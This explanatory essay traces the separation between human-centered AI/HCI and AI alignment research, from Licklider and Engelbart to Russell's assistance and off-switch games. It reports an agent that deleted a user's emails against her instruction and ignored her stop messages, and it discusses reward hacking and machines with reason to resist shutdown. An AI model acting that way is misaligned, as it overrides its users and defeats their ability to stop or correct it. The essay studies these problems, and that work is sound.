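# The human-centered AI movement and its separation from AI alignment research

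## Who the two communities are

Human-centered AI is an approach to artificial intelligence that aims to extend people's abilities and keep them in control of the systems they use. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals or values that people intend. Universities, companies and governments began to adopt the term "human-centered AI" in about 2018, and alignment research grew in the same years. Both communities set out to make machines that serve people, but they had little contact for most of that time. Human-centered AI drew mainly on human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers. Much of the early alignment work came from people who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

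### One inbox, two readings

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, gave an AI agent access to her email. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting directly on files, accounts or other software. Hers was OpenClaw, an open-source program that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions over WhatsApp. Landymore reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing yet. It began clearing the inbox. From her phone Yue typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer to end the program. She had trusted it because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

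The cause was a process engineers call compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and when a session outgrows the window, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the real inbox was large enough to fill the window. Yue's instruction to wait existed only in the chat, and the summary left it out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives the same cause, based on Yue's account.

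An HCI researcher asks what Yue could see, understand, stop and undo. The messages that Landymore quotes gave her no sign that the rule was gone. She could probably have stopped the agent. According to Tom's Hardware, people commenting on her mishap told her that OpenClaw had a hard-coded command, a message containing only the word "stop". She did not use it, and someone watching their email disappear is unlikely to look up the accepted wording. It is less clear whether she could undo the damage. The agent's own account, which Landymore reproduces, describes hundreds of emails as "trashed and archived", and mail programs usually let people restore both kinds. But *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails and calls it irreversible.

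That study, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a good example of HCI work on AI. It sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure and places Yue's case under "intervention or handoff failure", in which a person notices the problem and tries to stop it but does not regain control. Its main claim is that what a user can "know, see, stop, and undo" depends heavily on the agent's setup, above all on how much the agent does between the points where a person is involved. The same model on the same task can fail differently under a different setup. The repair that followed fits this view, because it changed the interface and left the underlying model as it was. In release notes dated within days of the accident, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list of messages that halt the agent.

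An alignment researcher would start by asking what objective the system has learned to pursue, and whether it will accept correction when a person wants it to do something else. If the agent would delete the emails even with the rule in its context, a longer list of stop words wouldn't fix the underlying problem. The agent's own account doesn't help settle this. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it wrote that it did and that it had violated it. But her question had just brought up the rule, and a language model can write a confession without any record of why it acted.

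The experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more informative. It gave a similar task to an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. In each of 100 sessions, the user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until instructed. Once the session had passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the software compacted it into a summary. A scripted message then asked the agent to continue, without permitting any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the rule was missing from the summary. The missing rule therefore explains most of the deletions, but not all, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction.

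Those 13 sessions should interest an alignment researcher most. They come from one model in one scripted inbox, so the rate is weak evidence about other agents. The experiment also leaves out the other half of Yue's story, because nobody orders the agent to stop midway.

### What each group works on

Five names recur in the history of the two fields, and writers often use them loosely. HCI and AI ethics are fields of study, and alignment is a research problem. Human-centered AI is both a movement and a design approach. The AI risk community is a set of people and organizations.

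| | Typical question | Typical method | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCI | Can people understand this system, direct it and recover from its errors? | Studies with human participants; interviews; analysis of real use | Interfaces and design guidance |
| Human-centered AI | Does this AI system extend what people can do and leave them in charge? | HCI methods applied to AI, with research on work and policy | Guidelines, principles and tools that keep a person in control |
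| AI alignment | Does the system do what people intend, even where its training gave no example? | Training experiments, tests of model behavior, mathematical models | Training methods and evaluations |
| AI risk community | Could advanced AI cause a catastrophe, and what would prevent it? | Forecasts and threat models | Research agendas, risk assessments, grants |
| AI ethics | Whom does this system harm now, and who answers for it? | Audits; comparison of error rates between groups; legal and historical study | Fairness criteria, audit reports, proposals for accountability |

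HCI is the oldest and broadest of these. *What's HCI?* reproduces the 1992 definition from the HCI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which covers the design, evaluation and implementation of interactive systems "for human use" and the study of what happens around them. *HCI*, a section of ACM's 2013 computer science curriculum, adds that the subject has to deal with cultural, social and organizational issues as well as perception and thought. Very little of this is specific to AI.

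Human-centered AI narrows HCI's subject to AI systems and adds a commitment to augmentation, which means using computers to extend human abilities rather than to replace the person. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe the research side as the study of how people and AI systems respond to one another, and of how people come to understand, rely on and direct a system. An HCI researcher can study a supermarket's self-checkout without a view on whether it should replace the cashier, but an advocate of human-centered AI is supposed to have one.

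Alignment is harder to define. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that the literature contains many definitions of the word, some of them incompatible. A common one requires an AI's goals, values and behavior to match what its creators or operators intend. But scientists do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, current systems have, so much research settles for a working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Yue's agent was misaligned under the working definition, whatever the cause, but it might not have been under the fuller one, because an agent that has lost an instruction can have good goals and bad information.

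Both versions also leave open whose intentions count. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes alignment with the developer from control by the user, and points out that more alignment can mean less user control, because a system may refuse an instruction that conflicts with its alignment training. The developer can count that refusal as a success, but an HCI researcher would at least want to know whether the user could find out why it happened and contest it. The paper also distinguishes alignment from control in general. A misaligned system pursues objectives that nobody intended, but people might still contain it with enough safety measures. Researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for a highly capable system.

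Two techniques from alignment research come up throughout its later dealings with HCI. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments of its outputs. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answers higher, then adjust the original model so that its answers earn high scores. Nobody has to write down what a good answer is, but the score is still only a proxy for what people want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that a chatbot trained to produce answers that users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. Earning the reward without doing what the designer wanted is called reward hacking.

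RLHF also assumes that people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI on tasks too hard or too long for them to check unaided. Even a list of several hundred proposed deletions can be too long, because few people would read every line before approving it. A second model might look for errors in a long program and point them out to the human reviewer, or a person might split a large task into pieces small enough to judge. But when AI supervises AI, somebody has to check the supervising AI. Leading developers already use AI for part of their internal oversight, and the Singapore document's contributors worry that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the arrangement.

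The AI risk community consists of the researchers, funders and organizations concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It did most of the early alignment work, but many of its members do something else, such as forecasting or policy. People outside the community can also do alignment work, as when an engineer uses RLHF to make a chatbot more helpful without ever thinking about extinction. Much of the literature uses "AI safety" as a label for this community's research, though the term now covers a wider range of work. The contributors to the Singapore document include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist prominent in the field, and staff of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. They also include employees of the main AI companies, officials of government safety institutes and Summer Yue.

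### Why AI ethics needs its own name

A third interpretation of Yue's accident appeared within two weeks. At Mobile World Congress, a technology fair in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford asked how anyone could build accountability into such agents. According to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), she complained that companies escape blame by saying that the algorithm did it, and demanded an audit that traces what went wrong and who is responsible. Her question is more about the company and the law than about Yue's screen or the agent's objective. Such questions are typical of AI ethics, the field that studies fairness, accountability and the present social harms of AI.

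Human-centered AI and this field are both concerned with the people a system affects today, and many researchers would accept either label. Still, a person can study how doctors read an AI system's advice without asking which patients the hospital turns away, and an auditor can show that a system treats two groups unequally without designing anything for its users.

The distinction matters because much of the measured evidence of division, from citation counts and surveys, compares AI safety with AI ethics. Even if safety and ethics papers rarely share authors, that doesn't show that alignment researchers rarely work with HCI researchers. That may be a reasonable guess, but it needs separate evidence.

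HCI is easily left out of such comparisons. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares AI safety with research on fair machine learning and on "human-in-the-loop autonomy", which covers robots and other automated systems that operate around people, but it doesn't include HCI. The paper associates each field with a characteristic danger: extinction for AI safety, inequality for fair machine learning, and physical accidents for human-in-the-loop autonomy. Their methods differ accordingly. Safety researchers forecast and try to align values, fairness researchers write criteria such as equal error rates across groups, and engineers of automated systems seek mathematical guarantees that a machine will stay within safe limits. The paper calls the fields "siloed", a judgment it bases on their histories rather than on measurement. Human-in-the-loop autonomy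 is the closest of the three to HCI, but its engineers often treat a person as a source of uncertainty to predict and guard against, rather than asking what that person can see and undo.

### What "distance" means

Two research communities can differ in who writes their papers, who funds them, where they appear, what counts as proof, or what people expect AI to become. Communities can be close in some of these ways and far apart in others. Two groups could get grants from the same foundation and never read each other's work, or meet every year at one conference but work for different employers. A joint workshop, such as those on bidirectional human-AI alignment (the view that AI should fit people and that people also need help to understand, criticize and adapt to it), gives the communities a shared venue and perhaps shared authors, but doesn't by itself change who funds them.

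One can in principle measure how separate the two communities are through their authors, funding and venues. Their authors are separate if few people write for both communities, or work with or cite members of the other. Their funding is separate if different funders support them for different purposes, and their venues are separate if different conferences and journals review and publish their work.

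Differences in standards of evidence are harder to count, but the two studies of runaway agents illustrate them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues worked from public reports of incidents that had affected people. Two of them independently judged a sample of 50 cases for inclusion and reached a kappa of 0.85, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. They did not estimate how common any failure is, because the reports cover only what became public. *Lost in Context Compaction* provides a controlled comparison with a rate for each condition, which public reports cannot, but a script plays the user, so an HCI reviewer could fairly ask how a real person would have behaved. An alignment reviewer could ask whether the failures in the incident study came from the model or from the software around it, which press reports seldom establish.

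Researchers' expectations about AI affect which of these questions they find urgent. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool, however powerful, has good reason to spend a career helping users see what it is doing and stop it. Researchers who expect AI systems to become more capable than their overseers will worry that a system could prevent people from stopping it.

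## Augmentation, mixed initiative and human-centered computing, 1960–2016

People were arguing about whether computers would remain tools long before anyone spoke of human-centered AI. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, a prediction Jonathan Grudin quotes in *AI and HCI* (2009), his history of the two fields. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, also from 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider thought it quite possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of its work, and he saw no point in fighting AI enthusiasts over it. He was interested in the time before that happened. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little military thinking by themselves before 1980. That left five years to develop a partnership between people and computers and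 fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

### Licklider's partner and Engelbart's clerk

Licklider began his argument for the partnership with a record of his own working hours in 1957. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio the same way. He had to spend hours converting the figures before he could read off the answer in seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical work it would involve.

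The computers of 1960 were little help with this, because a programmer had to foresee every step and the machine halted at anything unforeseen. Licklider wanted a computer that could help a person work out what the problem was, quickly enough to be useful during a battle. People would set the goals, suggest hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare events for which the machine had no routine. The machine would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data and draw the graphs. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", but did not explain that qualification.

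Licklider also noticed that people state a goal when instructing one another but list steps when instructing a computer. One remedy was to write programs that could work out the steps themselves. Another was to give the operator ready-made routines to call up by name, which Licklider thought simpler and unduly neglected. AI researchers mostly pursued the first approach, and alignment research later studied what happens when the stated goal is not quite what the person wanted.

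Two years later, Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report from the Stanford Research Institute to the Air Force, set out a program for increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. In his example, an architect at a screen three feet wide enters the survey of a hillside, digs an excavation with a pointer, adds walls and views the building as it would look from the road. The computer, which Engelbart calls the architect's "clerk", calculates that one window will throw glare onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect's notes grow into a linked structure that another architect, a builder or the client can load and explore.

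The computer was only one part of this. Engelbart listed four means by which a culture extends what people can do: artifacts, language, methods of work, and training. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person using all four, because a better machine would achieve little if people kept their old working methods. He doubted that intelligence was the limit on most people's effectiveness. He planned to start with computer programmers, so that any gain would speed up the rest of the research.

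*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the present argument over whether AI should be a teammate or a tool to these two texts. It associates Licklider with the teammate view and Engelbart with the tool view, but the texts only partly fit this division. Licklider did hope to think with a computer as one thinks with a colleague, but he didn't use Tong's word "co-equal", and he expected the machine to have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern recognition. Engelbart described the computer as an architect's clerk, which is more like an assistant than a tool. The clearer difference is that Licklider divided a job between a person and a computer, while Engelbart redesigned how the person works.

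Both differed more from the AI researchers of their day than from each other. In a passage that Grudin quotes, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 workshop, recalled that the aim had been to get away from studying human behavior and use the computer to solve certain classes of problems. Researchers could judge a theorem prover by whether it proved the theorem, but to judge Engelbart's clerk they would have to observe whether it helped an architect design a better building.

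### Competition for money and people

Grudin worked as an HCI researcher inside several AI groups and wondered why the two fields had so little to do with each other. By his account, HCI did well when AI fell out of favor and languished when AI recovered. Around 1960, after early AI programs had disappointed, the managers of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory looked for other uses for their large computers. A graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, got time on them and built Sketchpad, which had the first graphical user interface. Licklider himself then helped AI recover. In 1962 he became head of the computing office of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which went on to support AI lavishly.

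The size of AI's promises mattered as much as the money. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Marvin Minsky of MIT told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Researchers who believed such predictions had little reason to care about screen layouts or command names, since they expected intelligent machines to solve those problems soon.

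In 1973 the Lighthill Report all but ended British funding for AI, and ARPA cut its own programs. Over the next decade, Xerox, IBM and Bell Labs set up influential HCI laboratories. In 1982 HCI researchers formed SIGCHI, the ACM group that runs the field's main conference, CHI. By then Japan had announced a large AI program and Western governments were responding. By 1988 DARPA (formerly ARPA) had raised its annual spending on one AI initiative to $400 million in 2009 dollars. Grudin worked at MCC, an American research consortium founded in response to Japan's program. MCC rejected some HCI proposals because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity. Then DARPA lost patience with AI as well. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from more than 4,000 in the late 1980s to under 2,000 in 1991, while computer science departments hired HCI faculty and added HCI to their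 core curricula.

Some of Grudin's own evidence complicates the seesaw between AI and HCI. MCC hired many HCI researchers during the AI boom, including Grudin. An AI winter could also reduce HCI's funding. In the early 1990s, when AI was short of money, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computing, redirected a large part of its Human Interaction budget to AI topics. A program manager told Grudin that his proudest accomplishment was doubling the funds for natural language research. Grudin calls his article a social history and tests no causal claim, but the other obstacles he describes are more plausible because they don't depend on timing. AI was sponsored by governments that could wait decades for results on expensive machines, whereas CHI drew on companies that soon wanted a better product for a computer that ordinary people could afford.

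Terry Winograd moved from AI to human-computer interaction (HCI). His 1970 thesis, on a program that followed English instructions about toy blocks, made him famous in AI. *Terry Winograd ’66*, a Colorado College profile of its former student, describes how he gradually came to think that the goal should be computers that are better at working with people, not computers that replace them. The Outline, a news site, calls him the first of AI's true pioneers "to desert the faith". In *Shifting Viewpoints* (2006), his own history of the two fields, Winograd argued that a deeper division runs through both. In the "rationalistic" approach, researchers try to capture people and tasks in formal models. In the "design" approach, they build something, watch people use it and change it. If he was right, a researcher could move from AI to HCI and keep the same approach, and some HCI researchers had more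 in common with AI researchers than with colleagues in their own field.

Lieberman (2009), who had published in both fields, complained that HCI researchers thought AI was unreliable and that AI researchers thought interfaces were merely cosmetic.

### Skill and values

The term "human-centered" has more than one origin. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, traces it to the personal computer boom of the 1980s, when machines designed for experts reached ordinary users and designers began to study what those users needed. In Britain, "human-centred systems" came out of a labor dispute. Mike Cooley was a design engineer and trade unionist at Lucas Aerospace, where shop stewards responded to threatened layoffs in 1976 with a plan for some 150 socially useful products that the workforce could make instead of weapons. The company rejected the plan and later dismissed Cooley.

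In *Architect or Bee?* (1980) Cooley argued that computer-aided design was doing to engineers what the assembly line had done to craftsmen, by breaking up the job, setting the pace, and leaving the engineer to choose among options somebody else had prepared. Much of a skilled worker's knowledge is tacit, meaning the worker can use it but can't state it as rules. A system that runs only on stated rules loses that knowledge, and the next generation never gets the chance to acquire it. Cooley wanted machines that did the calculating and left judgment with the worker. A machinist, for example, would plan and program a cut at the lathe instead of receiving a finished program from an office upstairs. In the later 1980s the European research program ESPRIT funded a project on human-centred manufacturing along these lines, with partners in Britain, Denmark and Germany. Grudin also counts ESPRIT among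 the sponsors of that decade's AI boom.

Cooley's test is harder to pass than Engelbart's. An interface can be pleasant to use and raise output while its user slowly forgets how to do the job, which a usability test lasting an afternoon won't detect.

Batya Friedman's value sensitive design, which she began to develop in the United States in the early 1990s, gave designers a procedure for questions of this sort. They identify the people a system affects, including those who never use it, such as patients whose records hospital staff look up. They also identify the values at stake, such as privacy or autonomy. They study how the people affected understand those values and weigh them in practice, and examine which values a technical design supports or obstructs. They move back and forth between these inquiries as the design develops. In one project, Friedman and her colleagues changed how the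 Mozilla browser handled cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer, so that users could see what was happening and give informed consent. The method is good at revealing conflicts between values, but critics have objected that it gives designers too little guidance on whose values should take priority.

### Shneiderman and Maes, 1997

The argument between HCI and AI researchers became a public event in 1997, when Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated at two conferences. CHI 97 (1997) summarized the case against agents in its announcement of one debate, saying that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment". Shneiderman and Maes (1997) published excerpts from the debates as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

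Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which a person points at visible objects, sees the effect at once and can reverse it. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland, plotted by age and by the number of days they had waited for a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and the display showed how many had waited longer. His team took some odd lines on the plot for a bug, but they turned out to be drug arrests, all from one county on one day. He argued that no one would have known to program an agent to look for that pattern, but that a person could see it in a tenth of a second.

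His best argument was that people can take responsibility for a result when they can predict what the system will do. When an "intelligent agent" behaves in ways users can't predict, they stop feeling responsible, and the press starts to blame the computer for mistakes made by a programmer or an operator. He also said that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do, even if it would have helped them.

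Maes defined a software agent as a program that knows a user's habits and interests, acts without waiting for a command, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user changes. One of her group's agents sold used goods, and its owner could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, go no lower than $9, and hold out for most of two months. Her best argument was that there was no alternative to delegation. She said direct manipulation came from a time when one person used one computer and had placed every file on it. The Web was vast, disorderly and changing daily, and its new users couldn't program a video recorder. Better interfaces would not remove the load, because people don't want to do every task themselves. Maes said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

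Shneiderman and Maes both gave ground. He conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture, as long as the pedal still did what the driver expected. Maes held that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. She also thought they disagreed partly because Shneiderman studied professionals with well-organized data, while she studied amateurs on the Web.

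Neither Shneiderman nor Maes had much evidence about which approach served people better. Shneiderman urged the audience to run studies of real users doing real tasks, though his own case that day rested mainly on demonstrations. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Shneiderman said afterward that a colleague had used it to photograph the debate, and nearly all the pictures were out of focus because the colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the center of the frame. Shneiderman blamed himself, the photographer and the manufacturer.

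A questioner asked Maes about medical systems and cockpits. She replied that she had deliberately kept to applications where mistakes matter little, because an agent that is always right would be very hard to build. Suggesting the wrong web page, for example, does no harm. The agent that emptied Summer Yue's inbox in 2026 was doing the kind of work Maes had avoided, where mistakes can be harmful.

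### When should the system act?

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz proposed combining the two approaches. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the user or the system may take the next step, and the difficulty is deciding when the system should. Horvitz treated this as a problem in decision theory.

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used the text to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in. Horvitz initially trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

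Call the probability that the user has the goal *p*, and give each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

and the expected utility of waiting is

p × u(no act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(no act, no goal).

The system should act when the first sum is larger. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

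p* = [u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] / ([u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] + [u(act, goal) − u(no act, goal)])

The threshold is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of acting when the user does want it. The following table gives example utilities.

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | 1 | 0 |
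| System waits | 0.4 | 1 |
| System asks first | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The harm of an unwanted action is 1 − 0 = 1, and the benefit of a wanted one is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, because the user can still open the calendar by hand if the system does nothing. So p* = 1 / 1.6 = 0.625. If the probability that the user wants help is 60 percent, the system should still wait, even though the user is more likely to want help than not.

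The threshold depends on the situation. On a large screen, an unneeded calendar window covers less of what the user is reading, and if that raises the utility of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.5. It also falls when the user is in a hurry, because having to do the job by hand is then worse. It rises when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, because an interruption then does more harm. It is much higher for irreversible actions. If deleting the wrong email does twenty times as much harm as deleting the right one does good, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95.

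Asking first is a third option, which is a mild nuisance if the user wants nothing and a small delay if the user wants help. With the utilities in the last row, asking has an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.1*p*. The system should therefore wait when *p* is below about 0.29, ask when it is between about 0.29 and 0.89, and act without asking when it is higher. Asking helps most at *p* = 0.625, where acting and waiting each have an expected utility of 0.625, compared with about 0.86 for asking. If the question were annoying enough to lower the utilities in the last row to 0.7 and 0.5, asking would never be better than the better of the other two options.

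LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz accompanied the calculation with 12 design principles, several of which limit the damage when the estimate is wrong. Users should be able to start or stop the service easily, and a system that is unsure should do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't find a definite date in a message, for example, it opened the calendar at the likely week. It also waited before offering help, because Horvitz had found that people want more time to read longer messages.

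That timing study used several users, and Horvitz reports no comparison of people scheduling with and without LookOut, so Shneiderman's demand for evidence about performance went largely unmet. The rule also assumes that somebody has supplied the utilities and that the system is uncertain only about whether the user has one particular goal. Alignment researchers would later study machines that are uncertain about what people value. The estimate of *p* depends on the quality of the system's evidence, so a system that has lost an instruction like Yue's could follow the rule perfectly and still delete the mail.

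Even so, the rule has lasted. In slides for a 2026 university course on interaction design, Mutlu presents the paper as the foundational framework for systems that act on their own initiative.

### Human-centered computing as a funded field

In the same years, "human-centered" became a category of research funding in the United States. The NSF sponsored a workshop on human-centered systems in 1997. Rob Kling and Susan Leigh Star, who studied computing in organizations, argued afterward that designers of a human-centered system have to consider how it changes the organization around its users, as well as whether it is easy to use. Georgia Tech opened a doctoral program in human-centered computing in 2004, and by the end of the decade the NSF had a standing grant program of the same name. The division that ran it also ran Robust Intelligence, a program that funded AI. A researcher studying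 how people direct an AI system could plausibly have applied to either program, but the NSF had given the two subjects separate budgets.

In 2009, Grudin still expected AI and HCI to converge. Computing had become so cheap that machine learning ran on ordinary computers, where HCI researchers could use it and its users needed decent interfaces. He dismissed the revival of Good's forecast. He thought such exaggeration had lost AI the trust of neighboring fields and eventually of its sponsors, and he cited a study by the main American AI association that had found almost unanimous agreement that ultraintelligence was not on the horizon. He wrote that "Computers are not dangerous as long as they remain tools" under the control of people who understand the context. By then, a small group of writers outside both fields was asking what would happen if computers did not remain tools, but the convergence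 Grudin predicted did not include them.

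## How alignment research defined "human-compatible" AI, 2014–2019

The most influential of those writers was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. It could harm people without being hostile to them. A machine with the goal of making people smile, for example, might paralyze their faces into permanent smiles.

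Two papers from the summer of 2016 turned this worry into problems that computer scientists could work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) left superintelligence out of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* because they thought that talk of extreme scenarios easily became imprecise and that ordinary machine learning already raised the same difficulties. Their example was a robot that cleans an office. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (a negative side effect), or switch off its own cameras so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It can't ask about every stray object, but it still has to treat a lost phone differently from a candy wrapper (scalable oversight). It shouldn't experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

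*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) defined an accident as harm from a system whose designer had intended something different, and sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong. People have a small role in its main example, a robot that cleans an office. They own phones the robot might find and answer its questions, but do little else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original paper's five problems with real cases and argued that sorting accidents this way misses much of what goes wrong once a system is in use among people and institutions.

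The other paper came from the University of California, Berkeley, where Stuart Russell was a professor. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, so AI researchers who ignored philosophers took his concern seriously. In August 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), funded mainly by a grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks. In a statement published in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), he described the center as tackling what Bostrom had called "the essential task of our age".

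CHAI's stated aim is to turn AI research toward "provably beneficial systems", and it accepts that this requires social science, because what counts as beneficial depends on people. When CHAI was founded, Open Philanthropy listed research topics that included learning values from text and video, handling loosely defined terms such as "health", and making trade-offs among people. The founding investigators were all computer scientists except Tom Griffiths, a psychologist. Anca Dragan studied how robots and people interact, but none of the investigators came mainly from HCI.

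### Russell's three principles

Russell set out the argument for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). AI researchers had long followed what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. He thinks this is a mistake, because people almost never manage to state everything they care about. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and the gods gave him exactly that. Russell proposed three principles instead:

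1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is its ultimate source of evidence about them.

In Russell (2022), *If We Succeed*, "what people do" includes commands, requests, permissions, inaction and even the objects and institutions people have made.

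King (2020), in *A Human-Centered Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, reports an example from Russell that illustrates the second principle, the unusual one. A passenger tells a self-driving car to go to the airport. Under the standard model, the car has an incentive to prevent the passenger from turning it off, because it would then fail to arrive. Under the new model, the car treats an attempt to turn it off as a sign that it is doing something wrong, even if it can't yet identify what.

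Uncertainty produces this behavior only if the machine can still get evidence from people about what they want while it works. Otherwise, it can average over the possibilities and act as though the average were certain.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 Berkeley paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, gave this idea a mathematical form. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what someone values from how they behave. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning can infer that coffee is valuable, but its goal should be for the person to have coffee, not to get coffee for itself. Also, a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching, never shows the robot where the spare supplies are.

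Their alternative, which researchers now call an assistance game, has a human player and a robot player. It runs as follows:

1. A random draw fixes the starting situation and the person's preferences, written θ. The person knows θ. The robot knows only how likely each possible θ is.
2. Both players look at the current situation and choose an action.
3. Both earn the same reward, which depends on θ.
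4. Each sees what the other did, the robot revises its estimate of θ, and the next round begins.

In a small example from the paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

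Suppose θ is 0.48, so that the person likes staples slightly better. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that this person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04 at first, but the robot can read the choice as a sign of near indifference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51 instead of 47.84. Because they share a reward, the person teaches and the robot learns without either being programmed to do so.

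This only works if the robot reads the action as a lesson and the person expects it to. The paper also tested teaching in a navigation task, but an algorithm generated the demonstrations, so the test showed that teaching would help without showing that people teach this way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster way to solve such games and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In its solutions the human player again taught, but that player was still a mathematical model, whereas an HCI researcher would have tested the robot with people.

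### The off-switch game

Russell's favorite illustration of the standard model's danger is the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot with a fixed goal has reason to protect its off switch, even without an instinct for survival. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to alter a machine's goal so that it would accept being switched off. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a machine that was unsure of its goal would have a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

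The robot moves first. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's score is the result's value to the person, and switching off counts as zero.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
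|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

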